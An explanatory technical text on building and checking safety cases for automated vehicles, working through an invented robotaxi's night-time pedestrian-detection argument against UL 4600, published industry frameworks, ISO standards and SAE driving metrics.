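The night-time branch depends on a stopping-distance calculation. A car travels at its original speed *v* during the reaction time *t*, then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, so its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 18 m/s with a 0.5 s reaction time, it covers 9 m before the brakes take effect.

On a dry road, braking at 6 m/s² takes another 27 m, for a total of 36 m. The track tests showed detection at 45 m, which supports G2 with 9 m to spare. On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s² takes 40.5 m, for a total of 49.5 m, so the same tests defeat G3. The car would still be moving at 6 m/s, about 13 mph, when it reached the pedestrian.

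An author who had not separated dry roads from wet ones could have written that the car detects pedestrians at 45 m and stops in 36 m. Both figures would be correct, and that branch of the argument would look complete.

The easiest fix is probably to drive more slowly. At 16 m/s, about 36 mph, the car stops on a wet road in 40 m, with 5 m to spare. If the company slows its cars only in the wet, it also needs to show that they can recognise a wet road. Applying the lower limit every night avoids the need for that claim but makes trips slightly longer.

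Engineers could instead extend the detection range with better sensors or headlamps. They would need new tests showing detection beyond 49.5 m, and preferably at 55 m or more to leave a margin. New sensors could also invalidate evidence elsewhere in the safety case. Halving the reaction time to 0.25 s with faster computing would only reduce the wet stopping distance to 45 m, which leaves no margin.

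The company could also exclude wet roads after dark from the ODD, but rain can start during a trip. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The starting template covered detecting that the truck had left its ODD but lacked a claim that detection would trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues added that claim while working through the example. Narrowing the robotaxi's ODD would reduce its time on wet roads at night, but a car caught by rain at 18 m/s would still need 49.5 m to stop, so the company would want the lower speed as well.

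Even after these repairs, G1 is too broad. If someone steps out from behind a parked van 20 m ahead, a car on a wet road can stop in time only at speeds below about 11 m/s (24 mph). The company should limit G1 to pedestrians visible from at least 45 m and write a separate claim for hidden ones. Favarò and colleagues mention a suitable measure, a driving policy that limits speed where something blocks the car's view.

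The branch also has to be tied to the risk budget. Suppose half of the 0.10 allowance goes to night driving, the fleet has to brake for a pedestrian at night once every 10,000 miles, and one in ten late detections is fatal. In 100 million miles there would be 10,000 such encounters, and the budget would allow 0.05 deaths, or half a late detection, so the cars could detect a pedestrian too late only once in 20,000 encounters. A few hundred track tests at 45 m cannot show that late detections are this rare. An average detection distance of 45 m would not help, since many detections would then happen at shorter distances.

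### Looking for defeaters while drafting

The wet-road calculation is a defeater, a reason to doubt part of the argument. Version 3 of GSN has an element for defeaters. According to the online description of the notation by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any other element, including a strategy or an assumption. Drafters can therefore go through a branch element by element and write down what would make each one wrong.

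The night-time branch has several more defeaters. Sn1 would be weaker if everyone in the track tests wore light clothing. A1 would be wrong if engineers measured the 0.5 s on an empty track and the computer takes longer on a crowded street. The strategy would fail if the car detected a pedestrian at 45 m, predicted that she would wait at the kerb, and did not brake until she stepped out. This last defeater is the most serious because G1 could be false even if every test result were accurate. The argument needs a new sub-claim about predicting what pedestrians will do to address it.

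The drafter can respond to each defeater by answering it with evidence, changing the design or narrowing the claim. If none of these is possible yet, the defeater should stay in the document as an open problem. Someone outside the team is more likely to find awkward defeaters. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of those who developed the test methods, and Favarò and colleagues say this helps them identify defeaters.

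No list of defeaters is complete, and a team anxious to finish can fill one with doubts it already knows how to answer. A long list of answered defeaters therefore doesn't prove much. An independent assessor, who may also score individual claims, still has to look for any defeaters the team left out.

### Faults that a draft can hide

**Circular claims** indirectly support themselves. Suppose the company cites a million simulated crossings without a collision as evidence that its cars detect pedestrians in time. If the simulator's programmers assumed that the cars detect every pedestrian at 45 m, the result repeats the assumption. A reviewer can find the fault by following the support downwards until a claim appears twice. In a GSN tree, this shows as a loop unless the author has reworded the claim. In prose, the two versions may be in separate documents by different teams.

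**Evidence from a different software version** is easy to miss because it was once valid. Suppose the track tests used release 7, which detected pedestrians at 45 m, and the fleet now runs release 9, which detects them at 40 m. The dry-road margin has fallen from 9 m to 4 m, but the test report still gives the old detection distance. Someone can find the fault by comparing the release number in the report with the one on the cars. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, propose links that always lead to the latest version of a document. These links prevent people from citing an old report by mistake, but they don't help if nobody repeated the test. The report also needs to record the release it covers, so that software can flag a mismatch.

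An **unstated assumption** is a condition that the argument doesn't mention but that would alter the conclusion if it changed. The stopping distances above assume a level road. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the wet stopping distance rises from 49.5 m to about 55 m. Detection at 50 m would be enough on a level road but not on the hill. If the author lists "the road is level" as an assumption, anyone with a map of the district can check it. Adelard also recommends stating assumptions explicitly where another party is responsible for a claim. The robotaxi company might do this with the brake figures if they come from the vehicle manufacturer.

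### How published frameworks divide the top claim

A complete safety case, unlike the night-time branch, is too large to check by hand. Aurora's framework contains 460 claims, according to its slides (Aurora, 2024). With so many claims, the first division of the top claim largely determines which team examines which hazard, and which hazards every team is likely to miss.

The 2019 framework from Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, was the industry's first, Quartz reported, and followed a nine-month shutdown of the company's programme after the Tempe crash. Aurora bought the division in 2021 and adopted the framework. Wagner and Carlan, of Edge Case Research, published the first nine levels of theirs in 2024 for anyone to use. The main divisions compare as follows:

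| Framework | Top claim | Main branches | Where the night-time pedestrian belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads | Normal operation; faults and failures; finding and correcting safety problems; misuse and unavoidable events; a trustworthy company | Normal operation |
| Open Autonomy | The autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD | The organisation ("Live It Right"); the design ("Engineer It Right"); the service in use ("Operate It Right") | The design, with checks in use |
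| Waymo | The ride-hailing service poses no unreasonable risk | Architectural hazards; behavioural hazards; in-service operational hazards | Mostly behavioural hazards |

Uber ATG released only summary goals. Hunter (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, welcomed the publication but noted that it lacked strategies and context. Without those, a reader can see how Uber divided its claims but not why the subclaims were supposed to be sufficient. Hunter also discussed a cybersecurity goal about using over-the-air updates to shorten the time that cars remain vulnerable. He pointed out that an update can threaten safe driving as much as an intrusion can. A team working only on the cybersecurity branch could easily miss this risk.

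Aurora's division by condition makes it easy to miss combinations of small problems. Suppose a slightly dirty lens reduces the detection distance in the night-time example from 45 m to 40 m. The car can still stop in time, because it needs 36 m on a dry road. Worn brakes that lengthen the stopping distance to 41.4 m are also acceptable if the lens is clean and detects at 45 m. If both problems occur at once, the car needs 41.4 m to stop but has only 40 m. Neither problem is serious enough to count as a failure, so the team responsible for faults may never examine the pair.

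Beuse and Lieu describe how Aurora applies the framework by tailoring a separate safety case to each use. The case for trucks with a human operator on board contains claims about hiring, training and monitoring operators. Aurora removes those claims from the driverless case and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can reach a minimal risk condition after a fault. Aurora had to write its own claims for supervised road testing because UL 4600 doesn't cover it.

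According to the paper, each claim needs a single owner, which is difficult when the work crosses departments. Aurora also words some claims generally. For example, one claim is that the company reviews prevailing standards and documents its adherence, with no standards named. Aurora can therefore drop an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. However, a vague claim is harder to disprove, so the evidence supporting it has to be correspondingly specific.

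Beuse and Lieu advise against making safety cases mandatory because companies might then write them to satisfy an inspector and stop using them to examine their own work. That is a real danger, although a company under commercial pressure can write a superficial safety case even without an inspector.

Aurora reported that its safety case for the Dallas–Houston route was 97 per cent closed at the end of October 2024, and said it would not launch driverless trucks until the case was closed. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the company as "on the verge of closing" it. On 1 May 2025, Aurora announced that it had closed the case, begun regular driverless deliveries that week, and completed more than 1,200 driverless miles. Aurora has since credited its success partly to its care over its "lowest-level claims", the detailed statements that tests can support directly.

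The percentage is useful for tracking work but is a poor measure of risk. If it counted all 460 claims equally, about 14 were still open in October 2024, and those could have concerned paperwork or stopping for pedestrians. Aurora kept to its stated condition for launching, but it decided for itself that the evidence was good enough.

The Open Autonomy framework is organised around a company's work, including its safety culture, engineering and operations. This suits managers because each branch has obvious owners. However, the published levels concentrate on processes, and a team can follow every process and still build a car that cannot stop in 49.5 m. The framework also has no cybersecurity argument yet, though Wagner and Carlan plan one. Its top claim covers the "autonomous driver", not the whole vehicle, so they call for defined interfaces between the two safety cases. In the night-time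 branch, the figure of 4 m/s² would cross that interface. If the vehicle manufacturer measured it with new tyres and the robotaxi company assumed that it covered worn ones, each safety case could look complete without any evidence for worn tyres.

Waymo sorts hazards by source into architectural (such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position), behavioural (such as driving too close to a cyclist) and in-service operational (such as a stranger getting into the car). Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Mud on a sensor involves all three, since Waymo could design a better cleaning system, make the car slow down or have depot staff clean the sensor more often. Each team might therefore reasonably expect another to deal with it.

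Within the behavioural category, Waymo maps each test method onto five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to it
- whether the car was obeying traffic rules, avoiding a conflict or avoiding a collision
- whether its systems were working normally
- whether the method judges single events or overall rates

The map is useful for finding gaps. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that other road users start, so another method has to cover conflicts that the car starts.

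### Writing the argument alongside the requirements

Waymo had used most of its test methods for years before it wrote a formal safety case around them. Favarò and colleagues see this as an advantage because the case describes what staff actually do. Loba and colleagues instead want engineers to start the argument in the concept phase and develop it together with the car. They cite Hobbs and colleagues' warning that teams who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around it, and they say this bias contributed to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

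The night-time branch shows why it helps to draft claims early. If engineers had written G3 before choosing the sensors, the stopping calculation would have required them to detect pedestrians from beyond 49.5 m. Starting from the finished track tests would have tempted them to write a claim that 45 m could satisfy.

Loba and colleagues divide the life of an argument into three phases. In baselining, a team adopts a general framework not tied to any particular vehicle. During evolution, the team fills in the details of its own system, deletes parts that don't apply and adds missing ones, producing a new revision each time. Continuous maintenance begins when the vehicle enters service, and the team can change the argument or even the original framework based on what it learns there.

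Their evidence for this process is one small example, the truck in the snow. They do not compare teams that wrote the argument early with teams that wrote it late, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An early argument needs frequent rewriting as the design changes, but finding a 4.5 m shortfall on paper is much cheaper than finding it after buying the sensors.

### Argument patterns for learned driving models

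Some teams start from argument patterns, which Lee and colleagues define as reusable fragments for particular safety problems. Many existing patterns are designed for driving software that engineers can divide into parts. Wagner and Carlan's framework, for example, assigns hazards to functions such as perception and planning. An end-to-end model is harder to divide this way because it is a single neural network that learns to turn camera images into driving actions.

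*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two GSN patterns for cars that use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take instructions in ordinary language as well as images. A passenger might, for example, tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. One pattern argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other argues that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but never reach its destination.

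To fill in the patterns, Yu and colleagues extended hazard analysis and risk assessment, the standard automotive method for rating what could go wrong. They added "safe events", in which following an instruction has a good outcome. They listed nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, because the same instruction can be safe in one and dangerous in another. They then used the patterns to build a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera.

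The case study shows that engineers can organise an argument about instructions in this way. Its top claim applies only in the simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians move at random, so the study does not show that SimLingo would be safe on a real street. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions and for conflicts between different kinds of input.

An end-to-end model would also require changes to the night-time branch. G2 and G3 depend on a detection distance, but the model may have no separate output that shows when it detects a pedestrian. Engineers could instead measure where the car starts to brake. At 18 m/s on a wet road, the brakes must take effect at least 40.5 m before the pedestrian. This tests the behaviour that matters, but it gives engineers less evidence to explain late braking or predict how the car will respond to clothing and lighting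 they haven't tested.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering a safety monitor, a separate system that watches the vehicle and its surroundings and so reduces the trust needed in the learned component. If the monitor had its own pedestrian detector, the engineers would have to measure that detector's detection distance too. Assuming the same 0.5 s reaction time, it would also have to detect the pedestrian from more than 49.5 m away on a wet road at 18 m/s.

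## Checking the safety case against UL 4600

The robotaxi company found several faults in the night-time branch of its safety case by calculating stopping distances. Such calculations cannot reveal a missing branch, so the company also goes through UL 4600 clause by clause and notes every matter the case does not address.

Section 4 of the standard defines terms, and sections 5 to 17 cover topics from the safety case to its assessment. Koopman's *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022) follows the same numbering. ANSI explains that the work need not follow the order of the sections, so a company could start with maintenance if its depot opened before its software was ready.

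Some outside commentary on individual clauses relies on the December 2019 voting draft, which Underwriters Laboratories released for personal use. According to the public record of that draft, UL (2019), the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition.

### Clauses, prompts and notes

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by lists of prompt elements that the developer should consider in meeting it. Notes and examples explain the clause's intent.

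A prompt's number shows where it is in UL 4600. For example, prompt 6.1.1.3.a, which Koopman and Widen refer to, recommends adding up the item's risks. It is entry *a* in the list of highly recommended prompts under clause 6.1.1, in the section on risk.

As Mobility Engineering reports, prompts come in four grades. In the 2019 draft, the grades carry these obligations:

| Grade | What the developer must do | When the developer may depart from it |
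|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address the prompt in the safety case | Never |
| Required | Address the prompt in the safety case | When the prompt cannot apply to the item |
| Highly recommended | Address the prompt or justify leaving it out | When there is a sound reason |
| Recommended | Consider the prompt as good practice | Freely |

A newcomer can easily miss the difference between "mandatory" and "required" prompts because the two words mean the same thing in ordinary English. For example, the third edition covers platoons, in which several vehicles travel as a team. The invented company runs its cars individually, so it can dismiss a required prompt about platoons in one sentence.

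Declining a highly recommended prompt requires more justification. If the company decided not to add up its risks, it could give Waymo's reason, that a full total is not yet achievable, but it would still have to explain how it knows that many small risks do not add up to a large one. "Not enough data" would not be an adequate justification, since a partial sum is still possible.

UL lets a company address a prompt by excluding the situation from the ODD instead of changing the car, provided the company defends the exclusion as it did for snow.

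### The safety case, its risks and the people around the car

Section 5 requires claims, arguments and evidence. A folder of excellent test reports would fail because it lacks an argument for why the tests are sufficient. The night-time branch could be written in GSN or as a table, since UL 4600 does not prescribe a notation. The developer may also use different kinds of argument for different parts of the item. For example, it could rely on a functional safety standard for the brakes and on inspection records for the depot.

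Section 6 covers hazards and risk. A hazard log is one of the few documents that UL 4600 specifically requires, though ANSI notes that any reasonable method of listing the hazards can be acceptable. The company's entry for the wet road might record that a car travelling at 18 m/s needs 49.5 m to stop but detects pedestrians at 45 m. It would name the person responsible, give the new 16 m/s limit as the remedy, and link to the test showing that the cars obey it. This detail matters because an assessor could not check an entry that said only "wet roads: mitigated".

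Section 7 covers passengers, pedestrians and other road users, and includes the second edition's rule on leaving the vehicle on demand, which ANSI lists as clause 7.3.1.2. An exit button in the company's cars would have to work without a phone or a network connection, and the doors would have to open after a power failure. Tests should include a child and a wheelchair user.

This requirement's demands for safety and speed conflict when a passenger presses the button while the car is in the middle lane. The company would have to argue how long the car may take to reach the kerb and why an ill or frightened passenger can wait that long.

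A fire scene, one of UL's examples, is harder. A crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road, the traffic signals have lost power, and injured people are calling robotaxis to take them to hospital. The company can refuse those trips, but it cannot prevent a fire on a mapped street while a car is there. Its safety case needs evidence that the car will keep clear of hoses and crews, and that the dispatch software will stop sending more cars.

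### Sensing, perception and machine learning

Section 8 follows information through an automated vehicle, from its sensors to its brakes. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska applied this section of the first edition to an imagined driverless train to see how the standard would work in practice. They identified the hazards that the autonomy functions could cause and worked out the consequences for the ODD. They then examined how each stage from sensing to control contributed to the hazards and what would reduce the risk.

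**Sensing.** The developer has to allow for sensor data that is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Haxthausen and colleagues give two examples: a spot on a lens hiding an obstacle, and a low sun saturating a camera. They recommend combining sensors that use different wavelengths or physical principles, so that one condition is less likely to blind them all.

With a slightly dirty lens, the robotaxi detects pedestrians at 40 m, which leaves no margin on a wet road even at the new limit of 16 m/s. The company could satisfy the sensing clauses by showing that the car measures how dirty its lens is and slows down before the margin disappears. A supplier's data sheet for a clean lens would not be enough.

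Haxthausen and colleagues found that the first edition's sensor requirements were equivalent to those of the European railway standards as long as the sensors themselves contained no new AI technology, but that the requirements began to differ at perception.

**Perception** turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian 45 m ahead. The developer needs a documented, version-controlled set of test data that is large and varied enough to cover the ODD, and an ontology, which lists the kinds of things the system must tell apart. If the train's door monitor reports an adult when a child is in the doorway, it fails the test, even though the train would remain stopped in either case.

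Perception must also handle objects outside the ontology, such as furniture on a station platform or, for a robotaxi, perhaps a person carrying a mattress. The car needs to avoid the person even if its software has no category for them.

**Machine learning.** Clause 8.5 applies in addition to the perception requirements when a system learns from examples. Haxthausen and colleagues list several things the developer must show about the training data:

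- It is separate from the test data.
- It covers the ontology without bias.
- It includes events that are rare but would be severe if the system got them wrong.
- It covers the edge cases of the learning algorithm.

If wheelchair users make up one in 500 pedestrians, the network could miss all of them and still detect 99.8 per cent of pedestrians overall. Haxthausen and colleagues would reject such a system because its errors fall on one group.

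They also want a correct answer to count only if the network reached it for the right reason. In their example, the network should recognise a child by size and face, not by the doll the child is carrying. A robotaxi network might similarly have learned to associate pedestrians with the stripes of a crossing. Engineers could erase the stripes from test images and check whether detection gets worse. The requirement is hard to meet because this test catches only the shortcuts that someone suspects.

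A system that keeps learning in service would need an argument that nothing it learns can make it unsafe. Haxthausen and colleagues think this would be very difficult to show, and they recommend retraining the system only as a maintenance activity and then evaluating it again. The robotaxi company could do the same by freezing each release before testing it.

Developers can use *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) to organise this work. It provides argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence while engineers develop the learned component.

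For the main perception tasks, the imagined train uses one channel with conventional image processing or light sensors and another with a neural network. A simple voting program compares their results and takes the more cautious one. Haxthausen and colleagues treat the two channels as statistically independent, provided that neither has systematic errors, and multiply their failure probabilities.

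If each channel missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in a million. But if one in ten of the network's misses happened in fog or glare that also defeated the conventional channel, the pair would miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. A developer who claims credit for two channels therefore needs to measure how often they fail together.

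Haxthausen and colleagues concluded that driverless freight trains, metros and trams with this design could meet UL 4600, but that high-speed trains could not, because there was experimental evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. Their evaluation was a thought experiment with no real train or test data, and it left out the calculation of residual risk that they considered necessary for full conformance.

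The remaining autonomy clauses cover planning, prediction and control. The example of the pedestrian at the kerb falls under prediction. To satisfy that part, the company would compare what its software predicted pedestrians would do with what they did, and count separately those who stepped out when the software predicted they would wait.

### A perception clause for the robotaxi

Clause 8.4.1 covers whether perception performs well enough. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the clause as it appeared in the voting draft. The developer must report at least the rates of false negatives (real objects the system missed) and false positives (objects it detected that were not there), and may add "other relevant metrics". The last three prompts below paraphrase what Haxthausen and colleagues took from the rest of 8.4 in the first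 edition. The responses are invented.

| Prompt | Box-ticking response | Adequate response |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | "The system misses pedestrians in 0.3 per cent of images" | No late detections in 60,000 night-time encounters, counting a detection as late if the car could no longer have stopped |
| False positives | "Within specification" | One needless hard stop every 5,000 miles, using the same software and settings as the row above |
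| Other relevant metrics | "None needed" | Errors in estimated distance, and the delay between a pedestrian coming into view and being detected |
| Test data | "One million images from our cars" | A minimum number of encounters for each combination of street lighting, rain and clothing |
| Ontology | "The system recognises pedestrians" | Separate results for children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles |
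| Objects outside the ontology | "Not applicable" | Track tests in which the car brakes for any person-sized object, even if it cannot classify it |

The box-ticking response for false negatives contains a real measurement, but that measurement does not support the claim. If the 0.3 per cent of misses are scattered at random, a pedestrian missed in one image will almost certainly be detected in the next, a fraction of a second later. If they are concentrated on people in dark coats, the system may never detect 0.3 per cent of pedestrians. It would then fail in 60 of 20,000 encounters, while the risk budget allows one failure.

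The figure of 60,000 encounters comes from a standard statistical rule. If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so 60,000 encounters without a failure support a rate below one in 20,000. The fleet has to brake for a pedestrian at night only about 1,000 times a year, so collecting that many would take about 60 years. To collect enough sooner, the company would have to include pedestrians who came into view without crossing the car's path. Those people may be easier to detect, so an adequate response would compare their clothing, lighting and distance with those of people who did cross.

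False positives also carry risk, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. One needless hard stop every 5,000 miles adds up to 20,000 in 100 million miles. If one in a million were fatal, they would cause 0.02 deaths, against the 0.28 budgeted for collisions with vehicles and cyclists. At one in 100,000, they would cause 0.2 deaths and use up most of that budget, so the company also needs evidence for the fraction of needless stops that are fatal.

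The rates of missed pedestrians and ghosts must come from the same settings. Engineers can make a detector more sensitive, which usually reduces missed pedestrians and increases ghosts. If a company reported missed pedestrians at high sensitivity and ghosts at low sensitivity, the two rates together would not describe how any one car performs.

An assessor should also ask for the scoring rule behind the error rates, because UL 4600 leaves the choice of rule to the developer. The *Review of Testing* reports that one public benchmark counts a detection as correct if it is within 2 m of the real object. Under that rule, a system could place a pedestrian 1.9 m from her true position, on the pavement when she is in the lane, and the detection would still count as correct. The review also discusses the objection that overall error rates reveal little about safety, since some errors matter far more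 than others.

### From the engineering process to the assessment

The other sections cover how a company develops and operates the item. The table lists one topic from each, based mainly on the third edition's scope text, with an answer that could be sufficient.

| Section | Matter to address | What could satisfy it for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Engineering process | Sound development practice, with no particular process mandated | Records that link each requirement to its design, review and test |
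| 10. Dependability | Failures of hardware and software | A track test in which the main computer loses power at full speed and the backup stops the car |
| 11. Data and networks | Inaccurate data and communication faults | Tests with an outdated map and with the phone link down for the whole fleet |
| 12. Verification, validation and test | Imprecise or incomplete simulation models | A comparison of simulated and measured detection distances on wet and dry roads |
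| 13. Tools, bought-in and legacy parts | Defects in engineering tools | Deliberate errors in labelled images, to find out whether the checking tool catches them |
| 14. Lifecycle | Changes in the environment, in objects and in behaviour | Regular street surveys, with retraining when a new type of scooter appears |
| 15. Maintenance | Mistakes by maintainers and inspectors | A sensor check that keeps a badly cleaned car in the depot |
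| 16. Metrics | Safety performance indicators | A limit on late detections, linked to the claim about pedestrians |
| 17. Assessment | Self-assessment and independent assessment | A report by someone independent of the development team |

UL 4600 allows the most freedom in the engineering process. Many car makers use a V-shaped process, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing, but ANSI notes that UL 4600 does not require it. A company that releases software every two weeks can conform, but it still has to show that late changes do not bypass the tests.

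Simulation evidence needs its own support, because a simulator that overestimates grip on wet roads will repeat that error in every simulated stop on them. On 5 November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported a new ISO standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy and suitable for evaluating automated driving. The company could use the standard to support its answer under section 12.

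Bought-in parts are harder to check because the supplier may hold the evidence. For example, the 4 m/s² wet-road braking figure might come from a vehicle manufacturer that won't release its test data. The company can repeat the test on its own cars, which is probably quicker than negotiating for the manufacturer's records.

UL 4600 does not specify how to make sure people do maintenance well, and it has the same gap for remote assistance. A safety case can therefore cover the duty to clean a lens without showing that a tired worker will clean it properly. The automatic sensor check in the table helps because it depends less on that worker.

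UL 4600 also requires a security plan and includes prompts on matters that may be specific to autonomous vehicles. The company could meet the general part with its existing cybersecurity work. It would still need to address threats such as someone covering a camera with tape, because physical attacks on sensors are in scope.

### How the ISO standards feed the case

One collision could involve several standards. Suppose the robotaxi hits a pedestrian at night.

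If the brake computer failed, ISO 26262 covers the fault. Waymo explains that engineers using that standard give each hazard a risk level, called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and develop requirements to match. The levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The resulting analyses and tests can support the safety case's claims about faults.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every component works, such as when a camera cannot distinguish a dark coat from the road. Engineers using the standard look for situations in which the intended function is inadequate, then improve the function or restrict its use. They can add these situations to the hazard log and use their test results to support claims about perception.

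If the neural network missed the coat because few people in the training images wore one, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, also applies. According to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, it covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, including interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle, such as a cloud-based route planner. It also covers confidence in the software tools that engineers use to develop AI models. Evidence gathered for ISO/PAS 8800 could help with clause 8.5 of UL 4600 and with its section on tools.

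ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the whole automated driving system. The SAE paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes the specification's focus as design, verification and validation, with risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after deployment. The specification would help the company plan how the camera, network and brakes should work together, and how to test the combination.

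UL 4600 lets a developer use conformance with other standards as evidence in the safety case, and names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in particular. The developer still needs to check a certificate's assumptions before relying on it. For example, a supplier may have given a brake controller a low ASIL on the assumption that a driver would notice weak braking and press harder. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so the safety argument could be wrong even if the certificate is genuine.

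*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes two additional properties, including predictability, which is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. That could partly fill the gap, since a pedestrian can sometimes avoid a car that behaves as expected, but it would not help a pedestrian who isn't looking at the car.

UL 4600 gives limited help in mapping its clauses to those of ISO 26262. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) found that the first edition mapped only some clauses, on hardware development and change management. For the rest, the company has to work out which claim each ISO document supports and what is still not covered.

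### When ISO/TS 5083 makes a better frame

A team can organise its work around ISO/TS 5083 and use UL 4600 to check for omissions. This makes most sense for a car maker whose engineers already follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because ISO/TS 5083 extends the same kind of safety lifecycle and the company would not have to rearrange its departments and documents.

ISO/TS 5083 also suits a feature better than a service, because it defines the safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, according to the SAE paper. A manufacturer selling a Level 3 motorway feature has to show that drivers can take over in time, and UL 4600 doesn't cover this. The manufacturer would need a source of requirements for that handover whichever standard it chose.

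The invented robotaxi company has more reason to start with UL 4600, because its risks also depend on a depot, a phone network, maps and remote staff, all of which are part of the item. ISO/TS 5083 can supply some of the methods it still needs for designing and testing the cars. The SAE paper recommends using the two together, which seems sensible for a large developer. At a small company, maintaining two sets of cross-references may take engineers away from work on the hazards.

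### Does a long list encourage box-ticking?

A list of prompts nearly 300 pages long could turn safety work into form-filling. Engineers with a deadline may look for the shortest acceptable answer to each prompt, as in the middle column of the perception table, and managers may measure progress by the number of prompts answered. That number doesn't reflect how serious a problem is, because a prompt about false negatives counts once whether the system misses pedestrians in dark coats or misses no one.

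A long list can also discourage a team from looking further, because after answering hundreds of questions, people may feel that they have considered everything and be too tired to think of more. The length is a burden for newcomers, too. Koopman's guidebook, which he describes as a tour of a "much longer, fairly complex standard", is itself about 100 pages long.

In reply, Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the prompts exist to keep developers from missing something important. He compared UL 4600 with a standard for drug infusion pumps that helps ensure manufacturers do not overlook possible hazards. Nat Beuse, then at Uber, added that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

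UL also says its lists of prompts are not exhaustive and explicitly expects design teams to add matters relevant to their own item and ODD. A company that only answered the listed prompts would not meet this expectation. UL describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case.

The reply is persuasive about omissions. An engineer who has never thought about fire hoses or black tyre treads will do better with a reminder, and even a shallow answer gives an assessor something to question. Removing the prompts would make a careless team's gaps harder to see without making the team more careful.

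The argument for UL 4600's prompts is less persuasive about depth. The standard calls its list non-exhaustive, but that does not make anyone look beyond it. The third edition's prompts date from March 2023, so they cannot be relied on to cover hazards that became familiar later, such as a passenger giving spoken driving instructions to a vision-language-action model. Neither Koopman nor Beuse gave Mobility Engineering a count of hazards the prompts had caught or missed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

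The invented company can reduce the danger by writing its own hazard list before opening UL 4600. It can then record in the hazard log whether each entry came from the team, a prompt in the standard or an incident on the road. If every entry came from a prompt, the team has probably treated the standard as a form to fill in. If the prompts added 30 hazards to a list of 200, those 30 show roughly where the team's thinking was weak, and the company can look there for hazards that both the team and UL's committee missed.

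## Measuring driving behaviour with SAE's metrics and test guidance

UL 4600 lists what developers need evidence for but mostly lets them decide how to measure it. To measure driving behaviour, they can use the work of a task force on verification and validation within SAE's On-Road Automated Driving committee.

Verification checks that engineers have built a system as specified, and validation checks that the specified system is fit for its use. The invented robotaxi company lowered its night-time speed limit to 16 m/s after calculating stopping distances. Verification would show that its cars obey the limit, and validation would show that 16 m/s is slow enough for the streets they serve. A car that obeys the limit could still fail validation if pedestrians on those streets often step out from between parked vans.

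### From test procedures to metrics

The task force first set out to write test procedures. In March 2019, Pokrzywa's *SAE Global Ground Vehicle Standards* listed that project, J3092, on dynamic test procedures for verification and validation, as "in development". The task force was then finishing a review of more than 20 organisations working on automated vehicles. It was working on an information report but wanted to publish a recommended practice eventually. SAE's documents come in three tiers of increasing consensus: information reports, recommended practices and standards.

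Wishart, Como and colleagues published the review as a journal article, *Literature Review of Verification and Validation Activities of Automated Driving Systems* (2020). They called it the first step towards a testing methodology and planned to summarise it in another SAE document, J3209. SAE may have published, renumbered or dropped J3092 since 2019, so a developer should check SAE's catalogue before planning tests around it.

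Arizona created the Institute of Automated Mobility by executive order, and in August 2019 the institute began a project to define measures of safe driving. Como's doctoral dissertation from the project, *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (2022), describes a review of more than 50 papers that produced the first list of metrics. According to the institute's *Operational Safety Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, the project's fourth phase began in May 2022 and aligned the list with J3237, a forthcoming SAE document.

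Jeffrey Wishart worked on the Arizona project and chairs the SAE task force. This overlap gave SAE metrics that researchers had already tried out in simulation and at a real intersection. It also means many of the published trials come from people who helped design the metrics.

### What J3237 measures

J3237, *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems*, is a recommended practice that SAE International issued on 20 August 2025. Its metrics measure how well, and mainly how safely, an ADS performs the driving task. Developers can use them in testing, outside evaluators to monitor cars on the road, and investigators to reconstruct events.

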